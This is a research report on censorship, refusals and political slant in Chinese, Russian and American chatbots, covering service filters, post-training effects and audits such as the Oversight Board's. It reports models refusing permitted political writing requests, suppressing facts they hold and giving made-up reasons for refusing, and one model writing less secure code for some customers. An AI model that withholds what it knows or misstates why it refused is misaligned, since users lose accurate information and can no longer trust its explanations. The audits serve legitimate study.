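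A comparison with V3, another DeepSeek model, points more directly to post-training. On the questions that R1 avoided, V3 gave a stock answer to 12.9% and refused 0.5%. Selecting questions that R1 avoided exaggerates the gap, but R1's near-total avoidance on the balanced set suggests that most of it is real. DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same pre-trained model, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did after pre-training.

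The smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output avoided at most 0.3% of the questions, so avoidance does not pass automatically from one model to another. But a few examples can be enough to pass it on. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning problems and 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then avoided 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), and it did about as well as before on tests of mathematics and science. With ten examples that all used the same refusal, the avoidance rate was 98.5%.

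The behaviour also spread to other sensitive subjects that the added examples did not mention. A developer could therefore cause more refusals than it intended, so it is risky to assume that every refusal reflects a separate decision by the company.

### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

Researchers can also look for suppression by comparing R1's written reasoning with its answers, which may omit something the reasoning contains. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects from the same archive of deleted articles. They used DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025, so both the weights and the company's filters could affect the results.

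Twelve requests (1.9%) produced neither reasoning nor an answer. In another 72 cases (11.1%) the reasoning mentioned the subject, but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison subjects, such as the Nobel Prize in Physics or internet censorship in Iran.

The 72 answers are evidence that something intervened between reasoning and reply, but Qiu and colleagues can't tell whether DeepSeek trained the model to change the subject at that point or software replaced the answer. The keyword test is also crude, since an answer that paraphrased the subject throughout would fail it.

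Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to V3 as a new prompt, treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given, and listed the words missing from R1's actual answer. Among the most common were "review", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve". They regard this as a sign that R1 avoids analysis and evaluation, but this comparison is harder to interpret. A model would also use these words to give feedback on somebody's notes, so V3 may have been reviewing the reasoning instead of answering the question.

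The study seems to contradict Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1 skips its reasoning when it avoids a question. The discrepancy probably comes from differences in prompts, access and, above all, measures. Naseh and colleagues counted recitations of the official position, while an answer about Taiwan that recites it would easily pass the keyword test. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Naseh's team tested the smaller distilled models, but this is mistaken, because those models hardly avoided anything.

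### Information that Qwen usually withholds

To find out whether false answers come from a lack of knowledge or from training, Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) and the treatment of Uyghurs. GPT-4.1-mini supplied more than 1,500 facts for the answers, and a Google model checked them.

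The Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered the same question correctly. The researchers then tried to draw out more accurate replies by changing the prompt or training the models further. The smaller model originally gave 26% of the facts over ten replies to each question. After training that encouraged honesty in general, it gave 73%.

None of that training material dealt with the sensitive subjects, so the facts about 1989 must already have been in the model's weights. Longer answers and lucky guesses may explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it.

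The models could also identify their own false answers. When the researchers presented a reply as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Ignorance alone does not easily explain the false answers, because a model that had never learned about an event would have no basis for rejecting a false account of it.

Casademunt and colleagues obtained similar improvements from newer and larger models, including Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and an updated R1. No method removed all the false statements. The facts that remained missing may be absent from the weights, or training may still be suppressing them.

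The choice of questions limits the conclusion. The team began with 960 questions and kept those that Qwen3 answered least accurately, preferring ones it sometimes answered correctly to ones it always refused. The results show that Qwen3 holds a good deal of information that it usually withholds, but they don't show this for every suppressed event, least of all for obscure ones, such as a village protest for which censors removed all posts within hours.

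### Filters around the model

The strongest evidence of service filters comes from the traffic between a chatbot's server and the user's browser. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded this traffic for five Chinese services (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*). They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. The table counts each language version as a separate question.

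| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 (6%) |

All five services blocked some questions before the model began to answer and some answers after it had begun. Three also stopped after a web search had returned results. In one test that asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a complete and correct answer naming Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced it with a content warning. The model had produced the answer, so neither its knowledge nor its training caused the block.

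The services blocked questions very consistently. Four of them blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 every time someone asked it in Chinese. They blocked answers erratically, because the model words each answer differently and only some versions contain what triggers the filter. An auditor who asks a question only once may therefore record a refusal where the next user gets a full reply.

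Some service filters return refusals that look like the model's own replies. Doubao's standard refusal, "Sorry, I can't answer your question", appears on the page like any other reply, although a pop-up message also suggests changing the subject. An auditor who saves only the reply text could easily attribute the refusal to the model's training rather than a filter.

Ablove and colleagues counted only interventions from outside the model, so a service with a low rate of blocking may still refuse many questions. Doubao had the fewest blocks in their test but refused the most political requests in a 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues. The two studies used different versions and questions, but a company has less need of a filter if its model already refuses.

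DeepSeek's API also shows signs of a filter. Four of the 12 failed requests in the test by Qiu and colleagues returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and a code that means the server rejected the request. A language model generates text and can't reject a web request, so this message must come from the software around it. The other eight returned nothing, which could be due to a filter or an ordinary technical fault.

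The evidence for Russia is much more limited. The clearest case is the recording in which Yandex's assistant Alice replaced a correct answer about Bucha with a refusal. Sberbank's GigaChat may allow a comparison between a service and its weights. The service refused 33.5% of the Russian-language questions in the Ghent audit. In the forum user's informal test, the open-weight GigaChat 3 refused three of 21 questions (14%) and gave three answers with a pro-Russian slant.

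This comparison is very weak. The drop could be due to the missing filter, the newer model's training or the different questions. With only 21 questions, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 36%, a range that includes the Ghent figure. A useful test would be to ask the same version of GigaChat the same questions, once through Sberbank's service and once by running the weights directly.

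### Which explanation fits which behaviour

The four main explanations predict different things, and a model's reply can have more than one cause.

| Explanation | Behaviour it fits best | Evidence that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Errors about obscure people and events, whether political or not | A search of the pre-training text, and repeated questions to a version without refusal training |
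| Learned slant | Favourable wording that grows stronger in one language, including in foreign models | Two models that differ only in how much state media they learned from |
| Trained refusal or recitation | Stock replies from downloaded weights, and correct answers that appear only occasionally | The same questions put to a model before and after post-training |
| Service filter | Server errors, and answers that disappear from the screen | The same version tested through the service and from its weights |

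Missing information is least likely to explain how models respond to questions about famous events. Qwen3 and R1 contain plenty of information about Tiananmen, and R1's pattern of avoidance across languages doesn't match what missing information would produce. Missing information remains a plausible explanation for responses about obscure events, and for the errors about minor figures that Pan and Xu counted as inaccurate answers.

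There is good evidence that training text slants models' answers about China's leaders and institutions, since even American companies' models give more favourable answers in Chinese. The evidence is weaker for history, because few of the tests asked about past events. The low refusal rates of American models also suggest that training text is a poor explanation for refusals.

Training done after pre-training is the best explanation for both R1's refusals and its stock answers. The evidence doesn't settle how much of this behavior DeepSeek intended, because a few training examples can affect a model's answers well beyond the questions they cover.

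The most useful missing test, and one of the easiest, is to compare a model before and after post-training, since some developers publish the weights of both versions. If the earlier version describes the killings of 1989 when it continues an encyclopedia article, and the later version refuses to, post-training caused the refusal. If both leave out the killings, the cause is probably the pre-training text. The result would need careful interpretation, because recent web text contains many chatbot replies, and a model can learn to refuse from those too.

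Outsiders cannot run these tests on models whose weights are secret, such as the ones behind Alice. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies all at once, and that these are hard to separate from outside. An outsider who watches the network traffic can sometimes catch a filter replacing an answer, but separating the effects of pre-training text from those of post-training would require the company's help.

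## Refusals by American models about foreign governments

American models seldom refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics, but several often refuse to write a protest flyer against China's government. Most of the evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is a group of 20 experts that Meta set up to review its content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. The study examined whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism at home.

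### Ten models and ten places

The Oversight Board tested ten models in March 2026, two from DeepSeek and eight from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five "restrictive" places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five "permissive" ones that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

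The researchers picked four targets in each place: the government in general, an institution, a high office and a named person. They made seven requests about each target. Two asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing it. With five repetitions of each request, the researchers collected 13,524 usable replies.

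All the requests were in English and came from an Australian IP address. They went through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the optional content filters switched off, so the refusals, including DeepSeek's, probably came from the models themselves.

An automatic classifier sorted the replies and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a new sample. It counted a neutral or flattering limerick as a refusal, so the refusal figures include some deflections.

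### Refusal rates by model

The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about permissive places and 34% about restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) puts the rate for China at 45%. The models refused 41% of opinion questions for both groups and nearly all requests involving violence (94% for permissive places, 92% for restrictive ones), so they were not more guarded about restrictive places in general.

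The next table covers only flyers and limericks. The Oversight Board shortens some model names, so the table gives the exact versions.

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
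| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The remaining two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, refused often regardless of the place. The overall averages imply that together they refused roughly two thirds of requests about restrictive places and somewhat over 40% of the others.

DeepSeek accounts for little of the overall gap. With each model weighted equally, the eight American models refused about 16% of requests about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones, so removing DeepSeek narrows the gap from 20 points to about 18. The American models also differ from one another; three show practically no gap, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused requests about both kinds of places more often than either DeepSeek model did.

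DeepSeek ranked below Claude for openness when The Future of Free Speech compared eight chatbots on contested social and political issues. An earlier Claude Sonnet came third, and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba came last. DeepSeek V3.2 showed a slant on the Oversight Board's opinion questions, giving answers favourable to China's authorities in all 60 of its replies about them. Grok 4 Fast did so in about one of 60.

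The pattern is unlikely to be chance, even though the sample has only ten places. Four of the restrictive places had the highest refusal rates, followed by Taiwan and then the remaining restrictive place. If refusal rates were unrelated to whether a place was restrictive, the chance of an order at least this favourable to the Board's conclusion would be about 1 in 126. However, the Board picked prominent cases, so the result may not hold for every country with such laws. The test did not include Russia, Iran or Vietnam.

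Taiwan protects political speech well, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. (The Board's table of Taiwan results seems to attach some rows to the wrong models, but the Sonnet row agrees with the Board's other figures.) No Taiwanese speech law can explain this difference. Deference to Beijing cannot explain it either, because Beijing calls President Lai Ching-te a separatist and would probably not object to a flyer attacking him. The model may treat anything about Taiwan as a delicate subject.

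### The reasons models gave

The differences were largest for named leaders. For three of the American models, this table shows how many of five requests for a protest flyer each model refused.

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
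| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that violates Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarch a crime. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned, in response to a request about Xi, that criticizing him can be illegal in China. DeepSeek V3.2 declined to write a flyer about the Saudi government, citing interference in sovereign states as one reason.

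In other refusals, the models cited a general rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer about Erdoğan and said its restriction "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", yet it wrote all five flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar rule when it declined requests about Xi, but it did not refuse those about Trump.

A model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of why it refused. A model generates its explanation the same way as the rest of its reply, and it has no record of how training changed its weights. Once a reply has begun with a refusal, citing a rule about political figures is a plausible way to continue, whether or not the developer wrote such a rule.

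Gemini's references to lèse-majesté are slightly better evidence. In almost all its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, Gemini mentioned criminal penalties in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Such reasoning can influence the answer, but it can also omit factors that affected the answer. A direct test would be to add a sentence to the request saying that Thailand has repealed the law, then check whether the refusals stop.

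### Possible causes

The Oversight Board does not claim to know what causes the differences. It suggests that weak associations in the training data might explain some of them, and that post-training probably explains the more consistent ones.

**Concern for the user's safety.** The flyer request began "There is a protest in" and then named the place. When that place is Thailand, the sentence suggests that someone will hand out the flyer there and could go to prison for it. Models do not normally receive the user's internet address, so nothing in the request showed that it came from Australia. The test never mentioned Brisbane, and models might well write a flyer for a protest there. The Board nevertheless warns that models might not help demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against China, and Calvert and ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*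 (2026) repeat the example.

Other results also suggest that safety concerns explain the refusals. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive place, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the American models' refusals to help organise people in China fit the same explanation.

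Safety at a demonstration can't explain all of the refusals, however. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every flyer about a restrictive place, its overall refusal rate of 59% means that it would still have refused about 18% of the limericks.

Training text might explain the refusals about Thailand's king. English text about Thailand includes many reports of people jailed for insulting him, and a model could learn to associate criticism of him with trouble. This differs from the slant that Waight and colleagues traced to state media, because that slant appeared mainly in a country's own language. However, training text doesn't explain why Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, since they must have learned from plenty of similar text.

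American models may refuse these requests because of legal risk to the company. All six developers tell their users not to break local laws, and a developer could train its models to follow the same principle, or to refuse because it fears penalties in a foreign market. Google's two models make this explanation less convincing. Google faces the same legal risks with both, but Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A difference in how Google trained the two models seems more likely than a company policy on the Thai monarchy.

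Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to questions, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, thinks inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship (*An Export We Don’t Want*).

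### Earlier chatbots and questions about Putin

In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) studied older chatbots and came closer to testing contested facts. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Vladimir Putin, the war in Ukraine and Russian politics. For comparison, they asked about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians.

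Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's own search engine had the information. Its refusals largely matched censorship guidelines that Russian authorities had issued, according to leaked data from Yandex. When Bard did answer, it was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about the Kremlin's opponents, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than the other models, but still made more in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

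A match with the guidelines doesn't show that Google followed them, because anyone who wanted to keep a chatbot away from Russian politics would start with Putin and the war. Bard also refused questions on other subjects. VentureBeat's *Google Bard AI appears to be censoring Israel-Palestine prompt responses* reported that after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Bard would not answer any question about Israel or Palestine, however innocuous. But general caution doesn't explain why Bard refused questions about Putin so consistently in Russian. Whatever the reason, the refusals denied facts about the war to Russian speakers who were looking for them.

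Pressure from democratic institutions can also lead companies to make their models refuse political questions. Google and Microsoft made their chatbots refuse questions about elections after journalists and researchers had exposed bad answers and the European Commission had asked the companies for information (AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation*). The companies wanted to stop misinformation, but someone who only counted refusals would see models that avoid politics, not the reason they do so.

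Urman and Makhortykh later tested Gemini, Bard's successor, and found that it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

### From protest flyers to history

The Oversight Board asked for attacks on current leaders and opinions about them, not for accounts of past events. A model can refuse to write a flyer against Xi Jinping and still give a full account of June 1989. American models did roughly the latter in Pan and Xu's audit, where they refused very few questions. Those models were older, but the 45% refusal rate for critical material about China is so much higher that the kind of request probably matters a great deal.

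The Board's results suggest that a model's refusals can match a foreign state's speech rules even when that state hasn't ordered them. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for flyers about Cambodia's king, though nobody has produced evidence that Cambodia asked Google or Meta for anything. A refusal that matches a government's wishes is therefore weak evidence that the government pressured the developer.

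Thailand would be a good place to test for an effect on answers about history, because police there have applied the lèse-majesté law to remarks about events from centuries ago. They pursued the scholar Sulak Sivaraksa for doubting the traditional story of a royal duel on elephants in the 1590s, and prosecutors dropped the case only in 2018. If Gemini 3 Pro links criticism of Thai kings with crime, it might be evasive about long-dead kings as well. Researchers could ask it about that duel and about an equally doubtful legend about an English king.

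### Disclosure, and doubts about it

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests that affect their models' output, at every stage from training to deployment, and to explain how they respond to demands that conflict with human rights law. When a legal restriction or government pressure shapes a reply, the Board wants the user to get a notice naming the country and the rule. It also wants companies to check their models for restrictions learned by accident and to share the findings with businesses that build on those models. Google, Meta and X already publish some information about government requests to remove content.

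Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers the report more serious than the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on distorted answers, because the Board has data and the Commission's examples are nearly all hypothetical.

Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* is more sceptical about what will follow. The Board has no formal means of influencing the other companies, and none has publicly shown interest in working with it. It has long wanted a role beyond Meta, so it has something to gain from finding a problem that needs an overseer. It also depends on Meta's money, provided through an independent trust, but the results reflect poorly on Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick has one of the wider gaps.

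The proposed register of government requests would reveal direct pressure, but it would miss cases where a model picked up Thailand's rules from news reports. The proposed notices to users would require companies to know why a model refused a particular request, which the Board could not determine. If the model wrote the notice, the explanation could be as unreliable as Claude's rule about political figures. Companies could more easily publish how often each model refuses the same request about different countries, since they can measure that without knowing the cause.

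## Chinese and Russian models used abroad

Alibaba's Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, according to research that CBS News reported on 2 October 2026. CBS added that people had downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times and that American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use it.

China exports its information controls along with its software only if the controls are in the weights that foreigners download, many foreigners use those weights, the companies that adapt the models leave the controls in place, and people ask the finished products questions that set the controls off. There is strong evidence that foreigners use Chinese models widely, but very little on how often ordinary users run into the controls.

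### What comes with the download

The stock answers that Naseh and colleagues got from DeepSeek's downloadable R1 show that at least some controls are in the model's weights. These controls vary in strictness between models, even within one family. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies for the China Media Project. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence operations, paid for the work.

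In tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages but followed the Chinese government's position on human rights in Tibet. A larger Qwen3 model from 2025 refused questions that the older one had answered. The newer model defended the government's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when asked in Thai and Hindi.

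Other testers also found that Qwen3's behaviour depends on the language used. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) cites a May 2025 test by SpeechMap, a public research project. In that test, Qwen3's open-weight models censored topics critical of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less thoroughly in English, and only in some cases in Finnish.

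A model can be more informative on its developer's own service than when run from its published weights. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking. One was on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and had no internet access. The other was on Moonshot AI's international website and could search the web. The version without internet access kept close to official narratives on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The online version gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to use foreign sources, then stopped and showed a refusal.

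A foreign developer who downloads Kimi therefore gets the model's slant but not the filter. Connecting the model to a search engine may correct some of the slant, but the result depends on the sources it finds. Colville and colleagues think web access explains most of the difference between the two versions, though Moonshot may also have trained the online version further.

Colville and colleagues report that none of the ten companies' models was completely free of official guidance. A model can easily fail this test, because their definition of guidance includes "soft propaganda", such as playing down criticism and dwelling on achievements. They asked each question three times and published examples instead of rates, and they tested only models with Chinese origins. The study is good evidence that the slant exists in many models, but it can't show how common the slant is or how often an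 American model would fail the same test.

### How widely people use Chinese models

The 3 billion downloads cover the whole Qwen family, which has more than 460 open models, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Alibaba's cloud company had counted 40 million downloads by September 2024, according to Ito and Takaguchi (2025) in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*. If the two counts are comparable, downloads grew about 75-fold in two years.

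Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Software that sets up servers can download the same file thousands of times, and a single downloaded copy can serve millions of people. Download totals also don't separate foreign users from Chinese ones.

Traffic is a better measure of actual use. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* lists the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in one week of July 2026. Chinese models took the top five places and processed about 82% of the top ten's tokens. Neither Qwen nor Kimi was among the ten. American companies were sending more than 30% of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models, up from 11% the year before.

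OpenRouter's figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market. Large customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can buy from those companies directly, and the most used model that week, Tencent's Hy3, was free.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year and that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. Luria writes for Hirundo, a company that removes political restrictions from Chinese models and so benefits if customers think those models are widely used, but the figures come from outside the company.

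| Model family | Evidence of use | Products that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | More than 3 billion downloads by August 2026. Developers used it for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 | Airbnb's customer service, Thomson Reuters' in-house model, the Japanese company Abeja's models |
| DeepSeek | Two models processed 7.8 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter in July 2026 | A model from the American search company Perplexity, and NurAI in Malaysia |
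| Kimi | More than 240,000 downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking in its first month, late in 2025 | The coding tool Cursor's model, the legal AI company Harvey's new model |

The most widely used Qwen models are not necessarily the ones that refuse the most questions. In October and November 2025, developers downloaded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 9.5 million times and built over 2,800 models on it. The Qwen3 model that Colville and colleagues tested refused far more often and had 1.29 million downloads. Reports that "Qwen" is both heavily censored and very popular may therefore be describing different models. The newer models will presumably replace the older ones in time.

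ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that China watchers had expected censorship to limit the use of Chinese models abroad. One reason it hasn't may be that a company choosing a model to write code or handle bookings loses little if the model won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

### Questions about other countries

The controls on Chinese models can affect the answers given to users abroad even when they don't ask about China. CEIAS tested this with its 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia, then turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. DeepSeek V3.2 digressed similarly when asked about human rights in Estonia, ethnic minorities in Mongolia and press freedom in the United States.

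CEIAS counted a reply as a failure if material about China displaced much or nearly all of the answer. Kimi failed on about one in three politically sensitive questions and DeepSeek on about one in four. Both models tended to recite official Chinese positions, such as "non-interference in internal affairs", rather than openly refuse. These rates exclude questions about Taiwan itself, on which all four models did much worse.

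The next table shows the failure rates for the ten most sensitive topics, in English and in Mandarin.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Failure rates varied by topic, but not by whether a country was friendly or hostile to China. On political opposition, Kimi failed for 69% of countries in English and DeepSeek for 19%. The average for all four models on that topic rose from 23% in English to 65% in Mandarin. People who use these models in Chinese outside China, for example in Malaysia or Singapore, would see the most failures.

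Qwen's average failure rate of 14% comes largely from one question. When CEIAS asked in English what each country's policy towards Taiwan was, Qwen failed for 86% of countries. Its failure rate on the other nine topics must therefore have averaged about 6%. The same calculation for GLM gives about 4%. In English, these two models seldom inserted official positions except on territorial subjects.

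CEIAS attributes the diversions to China's rules on AI content. The rules may well be the original cause, but the diversions seem more likely to be a side effect of training. The rules don't require a chatbot to change the subject when someone asks about Estonia, and Alibaba faces the same rules as Moonshot. Naseh and colleagues saw avoidance of Taiwan spread to other subjects in a small model. Similarly, a model trained to recite a position when "human rights" appears next to "China" could learn to react to "human rights" alone.

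In the English run, about one in ten replies about places other than Taiwan failed (551 of 5,760), and all four models gave clear answers about history. These results are limited evidence of how the models handle contested events, because a general question about a country's history doesn't call for detail on any particular massacre. CEIAS also scored only how much Chinese material a reply contained, not whether it was accurate, so an answer about Turkey that left out the killing of Armenians in 1915 would have received a perfect score.

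CEIAS tested no American or European models, so the judge model's scores have no baseline. A baseline would matter most for the question about Taiwan policy, because many governments have a "one China" policy and an accurate answer has to mention Beijing. The score therefore depended on how much mention of Beijing the judge model counted as excessive.

### What companies change, and what they leave

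Developers can remove controls from weights they have downloaded, but many have no reason to look for them. Abeja, a listed Japanese company backed by Google and Nvidia, used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to build small models that work well in Japanese. Colville and colleagues asked its model in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang. It briefly listed the allegations, then added the Chinese government's denials. In one reply, it named Alibaba Cloud as its developer and stated that it was inclined to support the official Chinese position.

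The wording of a question could also make an adapted model answer more like the original. When the researchers used only the Japanese name "Senkaku Islands", Abeja's model answered that Japan controls them. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it answered that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times.

The Malaysian company Zetrix AI built NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, on DeepSeek's V3 with DeepSeek's help. It draws on Islamic scholars from across Southeast Asia. Colville and colleagues found that NurAI could give balanced answers on sensitive subjects in English but reverted to DeepSeek's usual behavior in Chinese, and sometimes when a question contained a typo. Fine-tuning had changed the model's answers to questions its developers expected much more than its answers to other questions.

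Retraining can also add restrictions without removing the original ones. An earlier China Media Project study, cited by Lingua Sinica, found that DeepSeek versions retrained outside China could still give problematic answers on subjects such as Taiwan. One version from India also refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi and would not accept criticism of his government. DeepSeek's original developers had little reason to protect Modi, so the restriction probably came from the retraining.

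Training aimed directly at the political restrictions works much better. Vals AI tested political answers and found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen endorse official Chinese positions less often than the original model, although Ozerov warns that the original slant can remain. Two companies report far larger improvements in models they modified themselves.

| Company and model | Test | Censored or slanted before | After |
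|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI, Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's list, in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hirundo's own 500 questions | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | Hirundo's own 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |

Both companies publish the modified models. Hirundo also sells this kind of work and wrote the test. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no outside replication of either company's results by 1 November 2026. Interpretic did not name the judge model that graded the replies or publish its method in detail, but it warns that a substantive answer isn't always correct.

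Scores of this kind also fall whenever a model stops agreeing with Beijing, whether or not its new answers are accurate. Hirundo calls its process "Westernization", which suggests a change of viewpoint rather than an improvement in accuracy. A good check would include questions on which the Chinese government is right and its critics are wrong.

Independent research makes large improvements plausible, though perhaps not as large as the companies claim. Casademunt and colleagues got far more facts out of a small Qwen3 model by training it to be honest in general. Anyone with suitable hardware can check the companies' claims, because the original and modified weights are both public.

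### Who runs into the controls

The audits measure how models respond to sensitive questions but not how often people ask them. A guest who asks Airbnb's assistant for a refund won't find out how Qwen answers questions about Tiananmen, and a programmer may use Kimi for years without mentioning Tibet.

The same model can be harmless in one product and a poor choice for another. If one question in a thousand is politically sensitive and a model fails on a quarter of those, it fails on one question in 4,000. That would be negligible for a booking service, but a homework helper gets many more questions about history and politics, from people who are less likely to notice when an answer omits a massacre.

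Some effects could reach users who never ask about politics. Companies use small "decision models" to determine which requests a larger AI system may answer, and many of these are built on Qwen. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) compared requests about China with similar requests about other places. On a 100-point scale, Perplexity's model rated the requests about China 16 points more deserving of restriction. The gap was 5 points for Google's equivalent and almost zero for OpenAI's, so some gap can occur without a Chinese base model.

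Leybovich also works for Hirundo, which used these results to promote its patch. If the results hold up, a chatbot that uses an American model could refuse a question about Chinese history because a Qwen-based component blocked the question first, and an auditor would record the refusal as the American model's.

Hirundo has also reported that Qwen3-Coder writes less secure programs for some customers than for others. Attackers could exploit 70% of the apps it wrote for an American defence contractor, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. Hirundo can't tell whether anyone intended this, and it tested in depth only one of 11 tasks, the one that had shown the clearest gap. The finding is a reason to test generated code, but it has no direct bearing on answers about history.

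There is also a good case for using these models. Start-ups in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria have built chatbots on them because they are free and adaptable, and one developer used Qwen to make a chatbot for Ugandan languages. People whose languages large companies serve badly may otherwise have no chatbot. A model that answers farming questions well is useful to a farmer even if it answers questions about Xinjiang badly.

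Foreign users can also do more about a bad answer from an open-weight model than from a closed one. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to help criticise Thailand's king, only Google could change the model. If a downloadable Chinese model refuses, a university or newspaper can examine the weights, retrain the model and publish the result. Few will have the money or skill to do this well, but the rest can use what those few publish.

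Relying on American models also has political risks. In mid-2026 the United States briefly suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The German AI professor Jürgen Seitz, in a commentary described by Lingua Sinica, took this as a reason for Europe to use open Chinese models on European servers while it develops its own. This would keep users' data out of China and avoid the Chinese companies' filters, but it would not remove any slant in the models' weights.

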